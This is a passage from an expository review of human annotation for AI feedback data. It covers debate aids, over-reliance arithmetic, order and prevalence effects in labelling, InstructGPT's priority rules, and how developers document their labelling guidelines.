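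The improvement after a debate partly reflects the low starting point. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group happened to start below 50%. The percentage after the debate corresponds to 53 correct choices out of 92. Tossing a coin would produce a result at least this far from half about one time in six, so it isn't clear that the participants did better than chance. The difference from the 48.8% in the other group could also be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that debate changes false beliefs than that it produces accurate labels.

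Debate did not improve accuracy in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Annotators who saw arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" side by side were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided annotators, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they also did not benefit when it was right. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. Two-sided explanations had a similar effect in Si and colleagues' experiment. Annotators who saw them were more accurate than those who saw a single explanation when that explanation was wrong, but less accurate when it was right.

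How much debate helps may depend on whether the debaters know something the annotator doesn't. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but gave no consistent benefit otherwise. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)* describes a design in which the annotator can question the debaters, who have reference sources to cite. The annotator can therefore check an argument against cited evidence as well as the opposing argument.

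### How reliance affects accuracy

Suppose an aid gives the right verdict on 85% of claims, and an annotator alone is right about 70%. Suppose also that the annotator's own judgment is equally good whether the aid is right or wrong. The accuracy of the final labels is then

accuracy = 0.85 × a + 0.15 × b

where a is the share of labels that are right when the aid is right, and b is the share that are right when it is wrong.

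| What the annotator does | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the aid on a random half of the claims | 85% | 35% | 77.5% |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Catches half of its mistakes but also rejects 15% of its correct verdicts | 85% | 50% | 79.8% |
| Catches half of its mistakes and accepts all its correct verdicts | 100% | 50% | 92.5% |

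An annotator who catches half of the aid's mistakes may still be less accurate than one who always accepts its verdicts, because the aid is usually right and rejecting even a small share of its correct verdicts can cancel the gain. If the aid is right 85% of the time, this annotator does better than the aid alone only by rejecting fewer than about 9% of its correct verdicts (0.15 × 0.5 / 0.85). This helps to explain why people with an accurate aid often do better than they would alone but worse than the aid itself.

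The aid's average accuracy can also be misleading. If a project uses people only for claims on which the aid has low confidence, the aid may be right about just 60% of them. An annotator who learned to trust the aid on easy claims and still always follows it will then be right 60% of the time, instead of the 70% they would reach alone. In practice, these claims are often difficult for people too, as they were in the experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, so ignoring the aid helps less than in this example.

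### Agreement on the aid's mistakes

An aid usually makes annotators agree more because it pushes them towards the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. The table shows what happens when two annotators see the same aid and both follow it either on every claim or on separately chosen random halves of the claims. Without an aid, each annotator is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. They judge equal numbers of true and false claims.

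| Aid | Accuracy of each annotator | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Right 85% of the time, followed on half the claims | 77.5% | 71.5% | 0.43 |
| Right 60% of the time, followed on half the claims | 65% | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Right 60% of the time, always followed | 60% | 100% | 1.00 |

In the last two rows, agreement is higher than without an aid but accuracy is lower. A team that measured only kappa would wrongly conclude that both aids improved the labels.

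Shared mistakes also make majority votes less useful. With 15 unaided annotators from this example, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. If all 15 saw the aid that is right 85% of the time and each followed it on half of the claims, the majority would be right only about 87% of the time, although each annotator would be more accurate than before. On claims the aid gets wrong, only 35% of individual answers are right, so the majority is usually wrong, and adding annotators makes a wrong majority more likely.

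Real annotators make some of the same mistakes even without an aid, so the loss would normally be smaller. If Jain and colleagues' unaided annotators had made independent mistakes, a majority vote of five annotators would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority votes, based on an average of 5.5 answers per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time.

Annotators can also agree because they miss the same errors. Hosking and colleagues describe agreement on factual errors in their first experiment as good (0.64 by AC1, a chance-corrected measure). But AC1 can be high when nearly everyone answers "no error", and crowdworkers in their second experiment gave this answer too often.

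To find out whether annotators are adopting an aid's mistakes, a team needs claims with known answers and has to measure annotators' accuracy separately on those the aid gets right and those it gets wrong. An aid that is 85% accurate would be wrong on only about 15 of 100 randomly chosen claims, too few to measure over-reliance precisely, so the team should deliberately include more claims that the aid gets wrong. The team could also ask annotators for a judgment before showing them the aid, as Carro and colleagues did. This takes more time, but it preserves a label that the aid couldn't have influenced and shows which answers changed.

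## Item order, batch composition and contrast between items

Even annotators who see no aid and no surrounding conversation have seen the earlier items in their session, and those items can affect how they interpret the guidelines. If the guidelines ask annotators to mark "severe" insults without defining the term, someone who has just read forty death threats will probably set a higher bar than someone who has just read forty complaints about parking.

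Earlier items can change a label in several ways. Contrast makes a mild comment look milder after a severe one. Assimilation has the opposite effect, moving a label closer to the one before it. Over a longer session, annotators may learn the task or get tired of it. They may also change their standard when a category such as abuse becomes rare, for instance by accepting increasingly rude comments or by counting slight rudeness as abuse.

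### A regression for the previous label

Researchers can estimate the influence of the previous item with a regression:

label = a + b × quality + ρ × previous label + c × position + error

Quality is a separate measure of the item, such as an expert's label. Position is the number of items since the session began, so c captures a steady rise or fall over time. The coefficient ρ (rho) is zero if the previous label has no influence.

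Suppose an annotator rates how insulting five comments are from 0 to 100, with 50 for an average comment. For simplicity, assume that position has no effect and that each rating is the comment's own value plus ρ × (previous rating − 50).

| Comment | Value on its own | Rating if ρ = 0.2 | Rating if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 58 | 42 |
| 3 | 50 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
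| 5 | 50 | 42.1 | 58.1 |

Comments 2, 3 and 5 are equally insulting, but their ratings range from about 42 to 58. The effect of one extreme comment fades quickly, and the rating for comment 3 is off by only 1.6 points.

A positive ρ indicates assimilation. It can also appear when some annotators are lenient and rate everything high, so a good analysis controls for each annotator's average. A negative ρ indicates contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one answer makes the other answer more likely. For example, an annotator who expects half the comments to be toxic may hesitate to label a fourth comment in a row as toxic. The regression can't distinguish contrast from the gambler's fallacy.

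### Yes-or-no answers and translation ratings

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, applied this kind of regression to existing crowdsourced datasets. Workers judged whether one sentence follows from another in one task, and which of two events came first in a second. Among workers who matched the expert labels at least 60% of the time, ρ was −0.17 for the first task and −0.57 for the second, both statistically significant.

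These values come from logistic regression, so they describe odds. If a worker would give an answer 50% of the time after the opposite answer, a ρ of −0.57 means that they give it only 36% of the time after the same answer. For −0.17, the figure is 46%. When the researchers included every worker, they found no detectable effect, possibly because some people had clicked the same answer throughout. (For the event task, the paper's table gives a positive value for all workers, although its text calls it negative.)

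Ratings of machine translations showed assimilation. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well each translation preserved the meaning of a reference text. At least 15 people rated each of the 12 sets of 100 items. For reliable workers, ρ was 0.030 overall and fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues think it fell because people were getting used to the scale. For workers whose ratings failed the quality checks, ρ was 0.192 and did not decline.

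Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a poorly rated one. Averaging the workers' scores reduced this gap only to 0.12, because all 15 workers had rated the translations in the same order.

The gap of 0.18 is larger than the regression implies, since a ρ of 0.03 should produce a gap of about 0.07 (calculated here). The discrepancy may have two causes. The regression measured quality by the average score of workers who had all seen the translations in the same order, so the quality measure already contained part of the order effect, which makes ρ too small. The comparison that produced 0.18 did not control for quality, so it also includes any chance difference in quality between translations that followed good ones and those that followed bad ones.

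A bias of this size matters little when researchers compare translation systems, because each system's translations come after good and bad ones about equally often. It matters more when they train an automatic quality metric on scores for individual translations.

Order had no detectable effect on reliable workers who rated the emotions in news headlines. They gave six other ratings between one anger rating and the next, for example, which may have weakened the influence of the earlier anger rating. The dataset was also small, with 1,000 ratings per emotion.

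### Hate speech labels over a batch of 50 tweets

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, examined whether labels changed over the whole session. They reanalyzed the labels that Kern and colleagues had collected with five screen layouts. Fifteen people had labeled each batch of 50 tweets. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive language".

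Beck and colleagues suggest that boredom or fatigue caused the decline, because it did not follow a pattern that contrast or assimilation would explain. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and label. For hate speech, it was significant in two layouts that asked about offensive language first. For offensive language, it was significant in the single-screen layout and the two layouts that alternated tweet by tweet.

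The reported p values (below 0.001) overstate how certain the decline is. The researchers randomized the order of the tweets within each batch, but all 15 people saw the same order. Each position in the batch therefore contains only 60 different tweets, and if the more offensive ones happened to come early, the labels of all 15 people would show a decline. The published standard errors are about as large as they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent. If two labels on the same tweet correlate at 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The decline in hate speech labels could then be due to chance (t of about 1.7), while the decline in offensive-language labels would still be significant (t of about 2.5). Beck and colleagues acknowledge that failed randomization could have caused the slopes, and that the fixed order prevents them from testing explanations.

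A fall in the share of items labeled as hate speech also doesn't show whether the annotators became less accurate. They may have missed hate speech because they were tired, or they may have learned to distinguish it from swearing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, where each news text had a known author, accuracy first rose and then fell, so annotators can both learn and tire within one session.

### Earlier documents in relevance judgments

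Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied order effects for decades. Their annotators judge whether documents are relevant to a search query, often hundreds for the same query. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) reviews this work. In a 1988 experiment by Eisenberg and Barry, people rated 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale, in increasing or decreasing order of relevance. They avoided extreme ratings at the start, apparently to save them for later documents. Huang and Wang later repeated the experiment with different numbers of documents and found no order effect with 5 or 75. They suspected that people who had to rate 75 documents became too tired to consider their answers.

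Scholer and colleagues studied threshold priming, in which the first documents people judge set their threshold for later ones. Participants judged 48 documents for each of three topics on a four-point scale. The first 20 were mostly of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group, and the other 28 were the same for everyone. People who had started with poor documents rated those 28 higher than people who had started with good ones, which is a contrast effect. Because the study used only three topics, it's unclear how much the size of the effect would vary between queries.

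Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, found mostly assimilation. They took 400 Bing search queries and hired 220 professional assessors. One group judged a target document for each query on its own. The other two groups first judged another document for the same query. Three people from each group rated each document as Bad, Good or Perfect, and the majority rating became its label. When the preceding document was Good or Perfect, the target's label tended to move towards that rating. After a Bad document, however, people were less likely to call the target Bad.

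The evidence is much stronger for Good documents than for the others. The reported p values for Bad and Perfect (0.003 and 0.009) seem to come from a test for two categories instead of three. They should be about 0.01 and 0.03. Some of the apparent assimilation may reflect leniency, because the same people rated both documents, and someone who readily says "Good" will say it about both.

Shokouhi and colleagues do not think their result contradicts the contrast that Scholer and colleagues found. A single good document hardly changes what people expect from a topic, but it may lead them to expect that the next document will be similar. Twenty good documents can change their idea of what counts as relevant. If both explanations are right, a regression on the previous label alone will miss the slower effect, so researchers should also include the average of all earlier items.

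In the largest test of document order, Sakai and colleagues collected eight labels for each of 32,375 topic-document pairs, covering 160 topics. Assessors gave four of the labels with the documents in random order and four with the documents sorted so that those ranked highly by most search systems came first. Proponents of the second order expected it to help assessors form an idea of relevance faster and agree more. A study of 240 pairs by Damessie and colleagues had supported this expectation, but in the larger dataset the difference in agreement was too small to matter in practice. Assessors also spent about the same time per document in both orders.

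The order of the documents affected which ones assessors considered relevant. Assessors who saw the popular documents first tended to favor them, and the two sets of labels could rank search systems quite differently.

### Standards that change when a category becomes rare

A content filter might delete the worst abuse before annotators see it. If annotators then start marking milder comments as abuse, the share they flag may hardly fall, even though the comments they see are less abusive overall.

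Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found this kind of shift in seven studies. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix did not change their judgments. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the shift reversed.

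Participants widened the category "blue" as blue dots became rarer. They did so even when Levari and colleagues told them this would definitely happen to the number of blue dots, asked them to be consistent, or both asked and paid them to be consistent. Participants who judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening also widened that category when threatening faces became rare.

The last study is the closest to text annotation. Participants read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether each should be allowed. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. They judged by their own sense of ethics, though, so the study doesn't show whether guidelines with rules for borderline cases would have prevented this shift.

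Later experiments have reproduced the effect under some conditions. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews the evidence and describes the effect as robust for colors and sounds when the category has no clear boundary and participants neither get feedback nor know how common the category is. The results are mixed when people judge whether two photographs show the same face. One study found that people said yes more readily when the target category was rare, another found a small effect, and a third found none.

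Feedback can reverse the effect. When people learn after each answer whether they were right, they usually become more reluctant to report a rare category, and they miss more cases. Lyu and colleagues explain that feedback reveals how rare the category is, since someone who keeps answering "no" and keeps being right can infer that cases are few. Telling people the category's true share in advance can have the same result.

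In their own experiment, medical professionals and 25 novices looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% during each block. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group became much more reluctant. But the 12 novices who started with feedback remained reluctant in the next block, which had none. Half of the cells at the start of that block were blast cells, yet these novices did not adjust over 120 trials.

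Annotators who practice with feedback on a set with few toxic comments might likewise keep missing toxic comments in a batch where such comments are common. This would fit Le and colleagues' experiment on product searches, in which the mix of answers in the practice items changed how often workers used each label. But most annotation projects give feedback on only a few items, so their annotators may fall somewhere between the two patterns.

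Annotators can also make more mistakes when one category is very common. *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, a thesis on search evaluation, compared sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were relevant. Participants made the most mistakes with the 90% set.

### Left and right in side-by-side comparisons

Comparing two chatbot answers side by side could avoid some of these problems. If an annotator has just read several terrible answers, both answers in the next pair may look better, but an equal shift in both scores does not affect the choice in the Bradley-Terry model.

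The position of the answers on the screen can add a new bias. Suppose annotators lean slightly towards the answer on the left:

P(left preferred) = sigmoid(r(left) − r(right) + s)

If being on the left adds s = 0.2 points to an answer's apparent score, annotators choose the left one of two equally good answers 55% of the time. If a developer always puts the new model's answer on the left, the reward model will score that model's answers 0.2 points too high. Assigning sides at random nearly removes the bias from the average. An answer that is one point better would win 73.1% of the time without side bias, and it wins 72.9% with random sides. But the side still influences each choice, so the bias remains in the label of any pair labeled only once.

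Side-by-side comparison also doesn't eliminate contrast between the two answers. A 200-word answer may seem long-winded next to one of 50 words and concise next to one of 800. If so, no single score describes how much annotators like it, and its estimated score will depend on which answers the developer paired it with. Side-by-side comparison then partly replaces bias from earlier items with bias from the choice of pairs. Graded judgments such as "much better" also bring back a scale whose meaning can shift, because a clear difference may look small after a pair with a much larger one.

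This reasoning rests on the formula and on results for single items. None of the experiments above measured how strongly people who compare chatbot answers favor one side, or whether the previous pair affects their choice. The translation ratings are the closest evidence on model outputs, but those workers rated one translation at a time.

Recent work also examines order effects in language models that act as annotators. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found that models judging the relevance of several documents in a batch gave later documents lower scores after highly relevant ones, an effect called threshold priming. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) tried to reduce this effect by giving the models personality traits. A simpler remedy is to have the model judge each document in a separate prompt, so that earlier documents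 can't influence the score. This isn't possible with human annotators, who remember previous items, and it costs more because the instructions have to be repeated for every document.

### Random order, reference items and balanced batches

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each annotator the items in a different random order. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the previous ratings typically differ from the average by 20 points, so that a single rating is typically off by 4 points (0.2 × 20). If five people rate the items in the same order, each item follows the same neighbor for everyone, and their average is still off by nearly 4 points. With five separate random orders, the errors partly cancel, and the average is off by about 1.8 points (4 / √5).

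Randomization doesn't correct individual labels, so it does little for the many datasets in which most items have only one label. It also doesn't remove a change over time that affects all annotators, but only spreads its effect evenly over the items. If the decline found by Beck and colleagues is real, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech in a randomly ordered dataset is still about 1.4 percentage points lower, and the share labeled as offensive language 2.2 points lower, than if annotators had judged every tweet as they judged the first (calculated from the slopes).

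Giving each annotator a different item order can also reduce agreement. When everyone sees the same order, a severe comment shifts everyone's next label in the same direction, which raises measured agreement. A team that switches to separate orders may therefore get a lower kappa even though its average labels improve.

Reference items are meant to keep the standard fixed. A team can show the same few comments with their correct ratings at regular intervals. Showing one after every nine ordinary items, for example, takes about a tenth of the annotators' time. Whoever chooses the reference items also decides what counts as mild or severe. That suits prescriptive annotation, but in descriptive annotation it replaces part of the opinion the team wanted to collect. A warm-up period is less intrusive. Sakai and colleagues describe one in an evaluation of search systems, where assessors first judged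 a small pool of documents to learn about the topic and could then revise those judgments.

Balanced batches contain a similar mix of mild and severe items throughout the session, so annotators' standards are less likely to drift. To build them, the team must estimate which comments are severe before anyone has labeled them, usually with a classifier or keyword search that will overlook some kinds of abuse. Balancing also doesn't show whether the annotators' standard is the right one. If the batches contain far more abuse than the platform does, annotators may apply a different standard from the one they would use on ordinary comments.

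Recording the item order takes almost no effort, and Beck and colleagues recommend documenting how labels were collected. If annotators saw different orders, researchers can later use the record to estimate ρ and the effect of position. They can also test for contrast directly by showing the same comment to all annotators, after a severe comment for a random half and after a mild one for the rest.

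## Labelling instructions and priority rules in RLHF

When annotators compare two chatbot answers, one is often better in some respects and worse in others. For example, a detailed answer may contain an error, while a cautious one may leave out what the user needs to know. A priority rule specifies which quality should take precedence. Few developers have published their rules. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI used one rule for the training labels and the opposite rule for the final evaluation.

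### InstructGPT's two priority rules

OpenAI asked annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the training data. In the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because "this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues wrote. They did not use this order in training because it would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request. The acceptable risk depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocuous requests.

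This reason applies more to harmful requests than to false answers. A model can avoid inventing a date without refusing to discuss history, so OpenAI could presumably have ranked truthfulness above helpfulness in training and left the question of refusals for later.

The paper describes the training rule without quoting it, but includes a long excerpt from the final-evaluation instructions. These define a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the premise rather than say the reason is unclear. A harmless output does not harm people, property, the environment or important institutions.

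For most tasks, according to the instructions, "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful". But annotators should choose the more helpful output if three conditions hold:

- it is much more helpful than the other output
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task doesn't seem to be in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice

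If two outputs are similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, annotators should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they can't tell. In borderline cases, they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

The excerpt doesn't define "much" or "slightly" and instructs annotators to use their best judgment, so two people who notice the same error can still disagree about whether the exception applies. Annotators also have to guess what the user wanted, because they didn't write the request.

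OpenAI first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guesswork about how someone would later use the output. The researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

A separate test of toxic language had its own priority rule. Models continued a sentence that might itself be rude or violent, and annotators ranked the continuations. If all of them were plausible, differences in toxicity counted for more than differences in plausibility. The instructions give 2 as the score of a plausible continuation, which is inconsistent with their own scale from 1 for "not at all plausible" to 7 for "excellent". The 2 may be left over from an earlier version, since Ouyang and colleagues write that they revised instructions throughout the project and corrected confusing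 passages.

### The same two answers under both rules

Suppose a user asks, "I have a bad cold. How can I get better quickly?" Answer A is well organized and covers rest, fluids, sore throat remedies and when to see a doctor. It also recommends antibiotics to kill the cold virus, but antibiotics don't work against viruses. Answer B is one line: "Rest and drink plenty of fluids; antibiotics won't help." It is true but leaves out sore throat remedies and when to see a doctor.

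An annotator knows that answer A makes a false claim about antibiotics, but she thinks it is more helpful than answer B because it covers much more of what the user needs. She chooses A if the instructions put helpfulness first and B if they put truthfulness first. The exception to putting truthfulness first doesn't apply here because the user wants medical advice. Her beliefs about the answers are the same in both cases, but a reward model would learn opposite preferences from her two labels.

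The rules don't always lead to different labels:

| Case | Helpfulness first | Final-evaluation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cold remedies; she recognizes the false claim | A | B |
| Cold remedies; she doesn't recognize it | A | A |
| Weekend plan for Rome; A gets the age of a fountain wrong | A | A |

In the second case, A seems both true and more helpful, so the order of priorities makes no difference. This matters because annotators often miss factual errors, as the section on evidence showed. In the third case, she can apply the exception because the error is small and little depends on it.

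The example assumes that the annotator judges helpfulness and truthfulness separately. Another annotator could reason that antibiotics won't help the user recover, so A is less helpful as well as less truthful, and choose B under both rules. The published definition of helpfulness allows this reading. A priority rule therefore has a predictable effect only if the definitions of the criteria don't overlap.

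The example also doesn't show how often the two rules would lead to different labels on real outputs. To measure that, a team could randomly assign annotators to one of the two rules and have them all label the same pairs.

### Screening for agreement with the researchers

OpenAI selected its annotators partly for how closely they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive texts, meaning any that could provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several outputs by overall quality. They also answered sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

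To select annotators, the researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own labels for both flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 for the written answers. They made the final selection subjectively. Candidates who often preferred different outputs from the researchers were therefore less likely to join the project, so the annotators' agreement with the researchers is weak evidence that other people share the researchers' preferences.

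Screening did not visibly increase agreement among the annotators. Those who passed the screening test agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5). A second group, which OpenAI hired through the same vendors without a screening test, agreed on 77.3% (±1.3). If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are about 0.45 and 0.55 (calculated here). The comparison doesn't show that screening reduced agreement, because the test measured agreement with the researchers, and the two groups may have labeled different outputs.

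Besides receiving the written instructions, annotators went through an onboarding process and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Other developers kept the criteria separate. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about training six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The table compares the three early projects with the most detailed documentation. For the two besides InstructGPT, the survey found no similar priority rule for comparisons.

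| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 project | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' task | Rank four to nine outputs | Chat with a model and choose between two replies | Write a prompt and choose between two responses |
| Criteria | Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in one ranking | Helpfulness and harmlessness in separate projects | Helpfulness and safety separately |
| Priority rule for training comparisons | Helpfulness first | None found | None found |

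For the terms "helpful" and "harmless", Anthropic's researchers largely let crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit", which they hoped would make the data more diverse. The crowdworkers still received a short explanation with some good and bad examples. The researchers recruited the most productive crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement.

This resembles descriptive annotation, but the researchers discarded some of the information that makes such data useful. Annotators could say how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers left out the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equally strong, so a near-tie either disappeared from the data or counted as much as an obvious choice. Similarly, OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark ties between InstructGPT outputs of similar quality, but dropped the tied pairs before training. If annotators mark a tie whenever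 two criteria favour different outputs, the training data will contain few of the hardest conflicts.

In Anthropic's harmlessness project, annotators tried to provoke harmful replies and then chose the more harmful of two replies. Training therefore has to treat the reply they did not choose as the better one. Someone who combined this dataset with the helpfulness dataset without knowing how the annotators chose would train a model towards harmful replies.

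Annotators who judge only one criterion at a time don't have to resolve conflicts between criteria. If a user asks how to open a locked door, an annotator working on helpfulness may choose detailed steps, while one working on harmlessness may choose a refusal. The developer then settles the conflict by deciding how much weight to give each dataset. For example, if 60 helpfulness labels favor the steps and 40 harmlessness labels favor the refusal, counting each harmlessness label twice gives the refusal 57% of the weighted total. The developer can therefore change which criterion takes priority without changing any instruction or label. Anthropic's researchers adjusted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in this way.

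Meta also used separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety when it collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Annotators recorded whether one, both or neither of the responses was safe. They also chose among four strengths of preference, which Meta used in training. Meta gave an explicit priority rule only to people doing a separate task, writing example answers. They had to put harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness if a prompt could lead to a problematic response.

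The only explicit priority rule Chalkidis found for comparisons used in training is InstructGPT's, which put helpfulness first. His findings on these comparisons therefore don't support his conclusion that a few early projects told annotators to put harmlessness above helpfulness.

Priority rules can be more necessary when the list of criteria is longer. The labeling criteria for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing, but the survey found no order of priority among them. In the cold example, conciseness favors B while helpfulness may favor A, so an annotator using this list would have to decide which matters more.

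### Criteria written for each prompt

A team can write criteria for each prompt instead of ranking the same few qualities for every prompt. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Omni-Reward* for a set of 3,725 comparisons that tests reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote one or more criteria for each pair of responses. Three annotators then independently judged which response met each criterion better, or whether the two were tied. Pairs of text responses averaged 2.7 criteria, and pairs of generated images averaged 7.6.

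In one example, two models each wrote a poem about a picture of two cats resting on shoes. The criterion was whether the first stanza vividly described the cats and their position. An annotator can prefer one poem overall and still agree that the other describes the cats better. A criterion about humor could reverse the label for the same pair, and both labels would be right. But a developer who wants to train a model to write better poems still has to decide how much priority to give vividness and humor when combining the labels into one score.

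Models that act as judges don't always follow a written criterion. Jin and colleagues first asked models for their preferences without a criterion, then gave them one and measured their accuracy. Accuracy was 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini on pairs where the correct label conflicted with the model's original preference than on pairs where the two agreed. This suggests the models partly stuck to their own preferences. However, the conflicting pairs may also have been harder, since they include pairs that the model had simply misjudged the first time.

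*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed criteria for 1,331 comparisons of answers to Chinese legal tasks. People with legal expertise listed the points a good answer to each question should contain. One question asks what an authority should do if a company doesn't pay a 70,000 yuan fine. According to the list, the answer should mention a written demand for payment, a late penalty of 3% of the fine per day (up to the amount of the fine), and an application to a court within three months.

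One response gave the 3% rate and the upper limit. The other answered in clear steps but mentioned only "a specified proportion" of the fine. The list shows why the first response is better, though someone without legal training might prefer the second for its structure.

Five law students checked the comparisons using guidelines with a priority rule. They first compared the final answers against the listed points. If the answers were similar on these, a clear problem such as a serious professional error could decide the choice. They considered the reasoning behind an answer only when the final answers were close in quality. If they thought a listed point was wrong, they could explain this in a note.

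Such detailed comparisons take a long time. The students spent 560 hours on them, or about 25 minutes for each comparison in the final dataset, not counting the time spent writing the criteria.

### Agreement after contested items are removed

Both projects report fairly high agreement, but neither shows that the written criteria raised it, partly because both removed contested items. Removing these items can raise agreement even if no annotator changes an answer. For example, if two annotators agree on 75 of 100 comparisons and the researchers delete 15 of the 25 on which they disagree, agreement rises from 75% to 88% (75 of 85). With balanced labels, kappa rises from 0.50 to 0.76.

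Jin and colleagues removed 23% of their samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not reach a consensus. They therefore removed about one in five of the samples with acceptable criteria (15 / 77) because of disagreement. They report an alpha of 0.701, but don't make clear whether they calculated it before or after these removals. If after, it measures agreement only on the easier samples that remained.

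Even an alpha calculated before the removals would have nothing to be compared with, because no group labelled without criteria. The three annotators were also PhD students who co-authored the paper, so they probably shared an understanding of the task. The guidelines also required them to examine both responses before writing a criterion. They could therefore choose a criterion on which the responses clearly differed, which makes agreement more likely than if they had written it in advance.

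Huang and colleagues removed close cases before the students saw them. They scored responses automatically, mostly with a language model that used the written criteria, and kept only pairs in which the better response scored at least 10% higher. They then deleted every pair on which a student disagreed with the automatic preference.

In a double-blind check of what the researchers describe as 5% of the pairs, two people agreed on 79.2%, or 83.9% when ties were excluded. These percentages are consistent with 99 matches among 125 pairs, but 125 is nearly twice 5% of the final dataset (calculated here). The check may therefore have included pairs that the researchers later deleted, which would make it a fairer measure of agreement, though it would still leave out pairs with similar automatic scores.

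Agreement between two people was highest for legal writing tasks, at 96%, compared with 65% to 76% for the other four categories. This is surprising because writing tasks have long answers and many criteria. It is possibly because only these tasks came with the automatic scorer's explanation of its scores, and seeing the same explanation can make people agree more even when it is wrong. But each category had few pairs, so chance could explain part of the difference.

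To test whether criteria raise agreement, researchers could randomly assign half of the annotators to receive the criteria and the other half to receive only a general question about quality. Both halves would label the same pairs, and the researchers would calculate agreement before removing any pairs. They would also have to finalize the criteria before anyone saw the responses.

Huang and colleagues compared the judgments of language models, not human annotators, with and without asking the models to write their own criteria for each question before choosing an answer. With criteria, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.9% for GPT-4o but fell from 80.7% to 71.8% for Kimi-K2.5. The researchers suspect that the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, that missed the legal issue.

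Giving the models a reference answer helped much more. For example, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 80.5% to 88.7%. Some of this gain is expected because the people who wrote the criteria behind the labels had used the same reference answers. Still, the result suggests that specific information about a question helps more than a general list of good qualities.

### Public and private guidelines

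Most guidelines for annotators who label responses for large chatbots are not public. Chalkidis searched each developer's documents for answers to ten questions, including how annotators should resolve conflicts and how the company hired and trained them. He graded the level of detail from 0 to 4. Only the developers of the GPT, Claude and Llama families had ever published high-quality information, and in each case it came from early projects.

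InstructGPT is the only project in the survey that shared its guidelines as a document. Anthropic published excerpts and screenshots from its 2022 project, along with about 160,000 comparisons. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 briefly describes the same labeling process as for InstructGPT, but Chalkidis found no order of priorities in it or in OpenAI's later reports. The documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention workers who select preferred outputs and evaluate them against various criteria. He found no specific information about how Google trained or screened its annotators for Gemini.

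Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline. Companies may want to protect a competitive advantage or have little new to report about human feedback. Their reports have also shifted towards reasoning and other new abilities, and the companies increasingly train on data generated or judged by models. Meta, for example, reports that models generated most of the training data for Llama 3.

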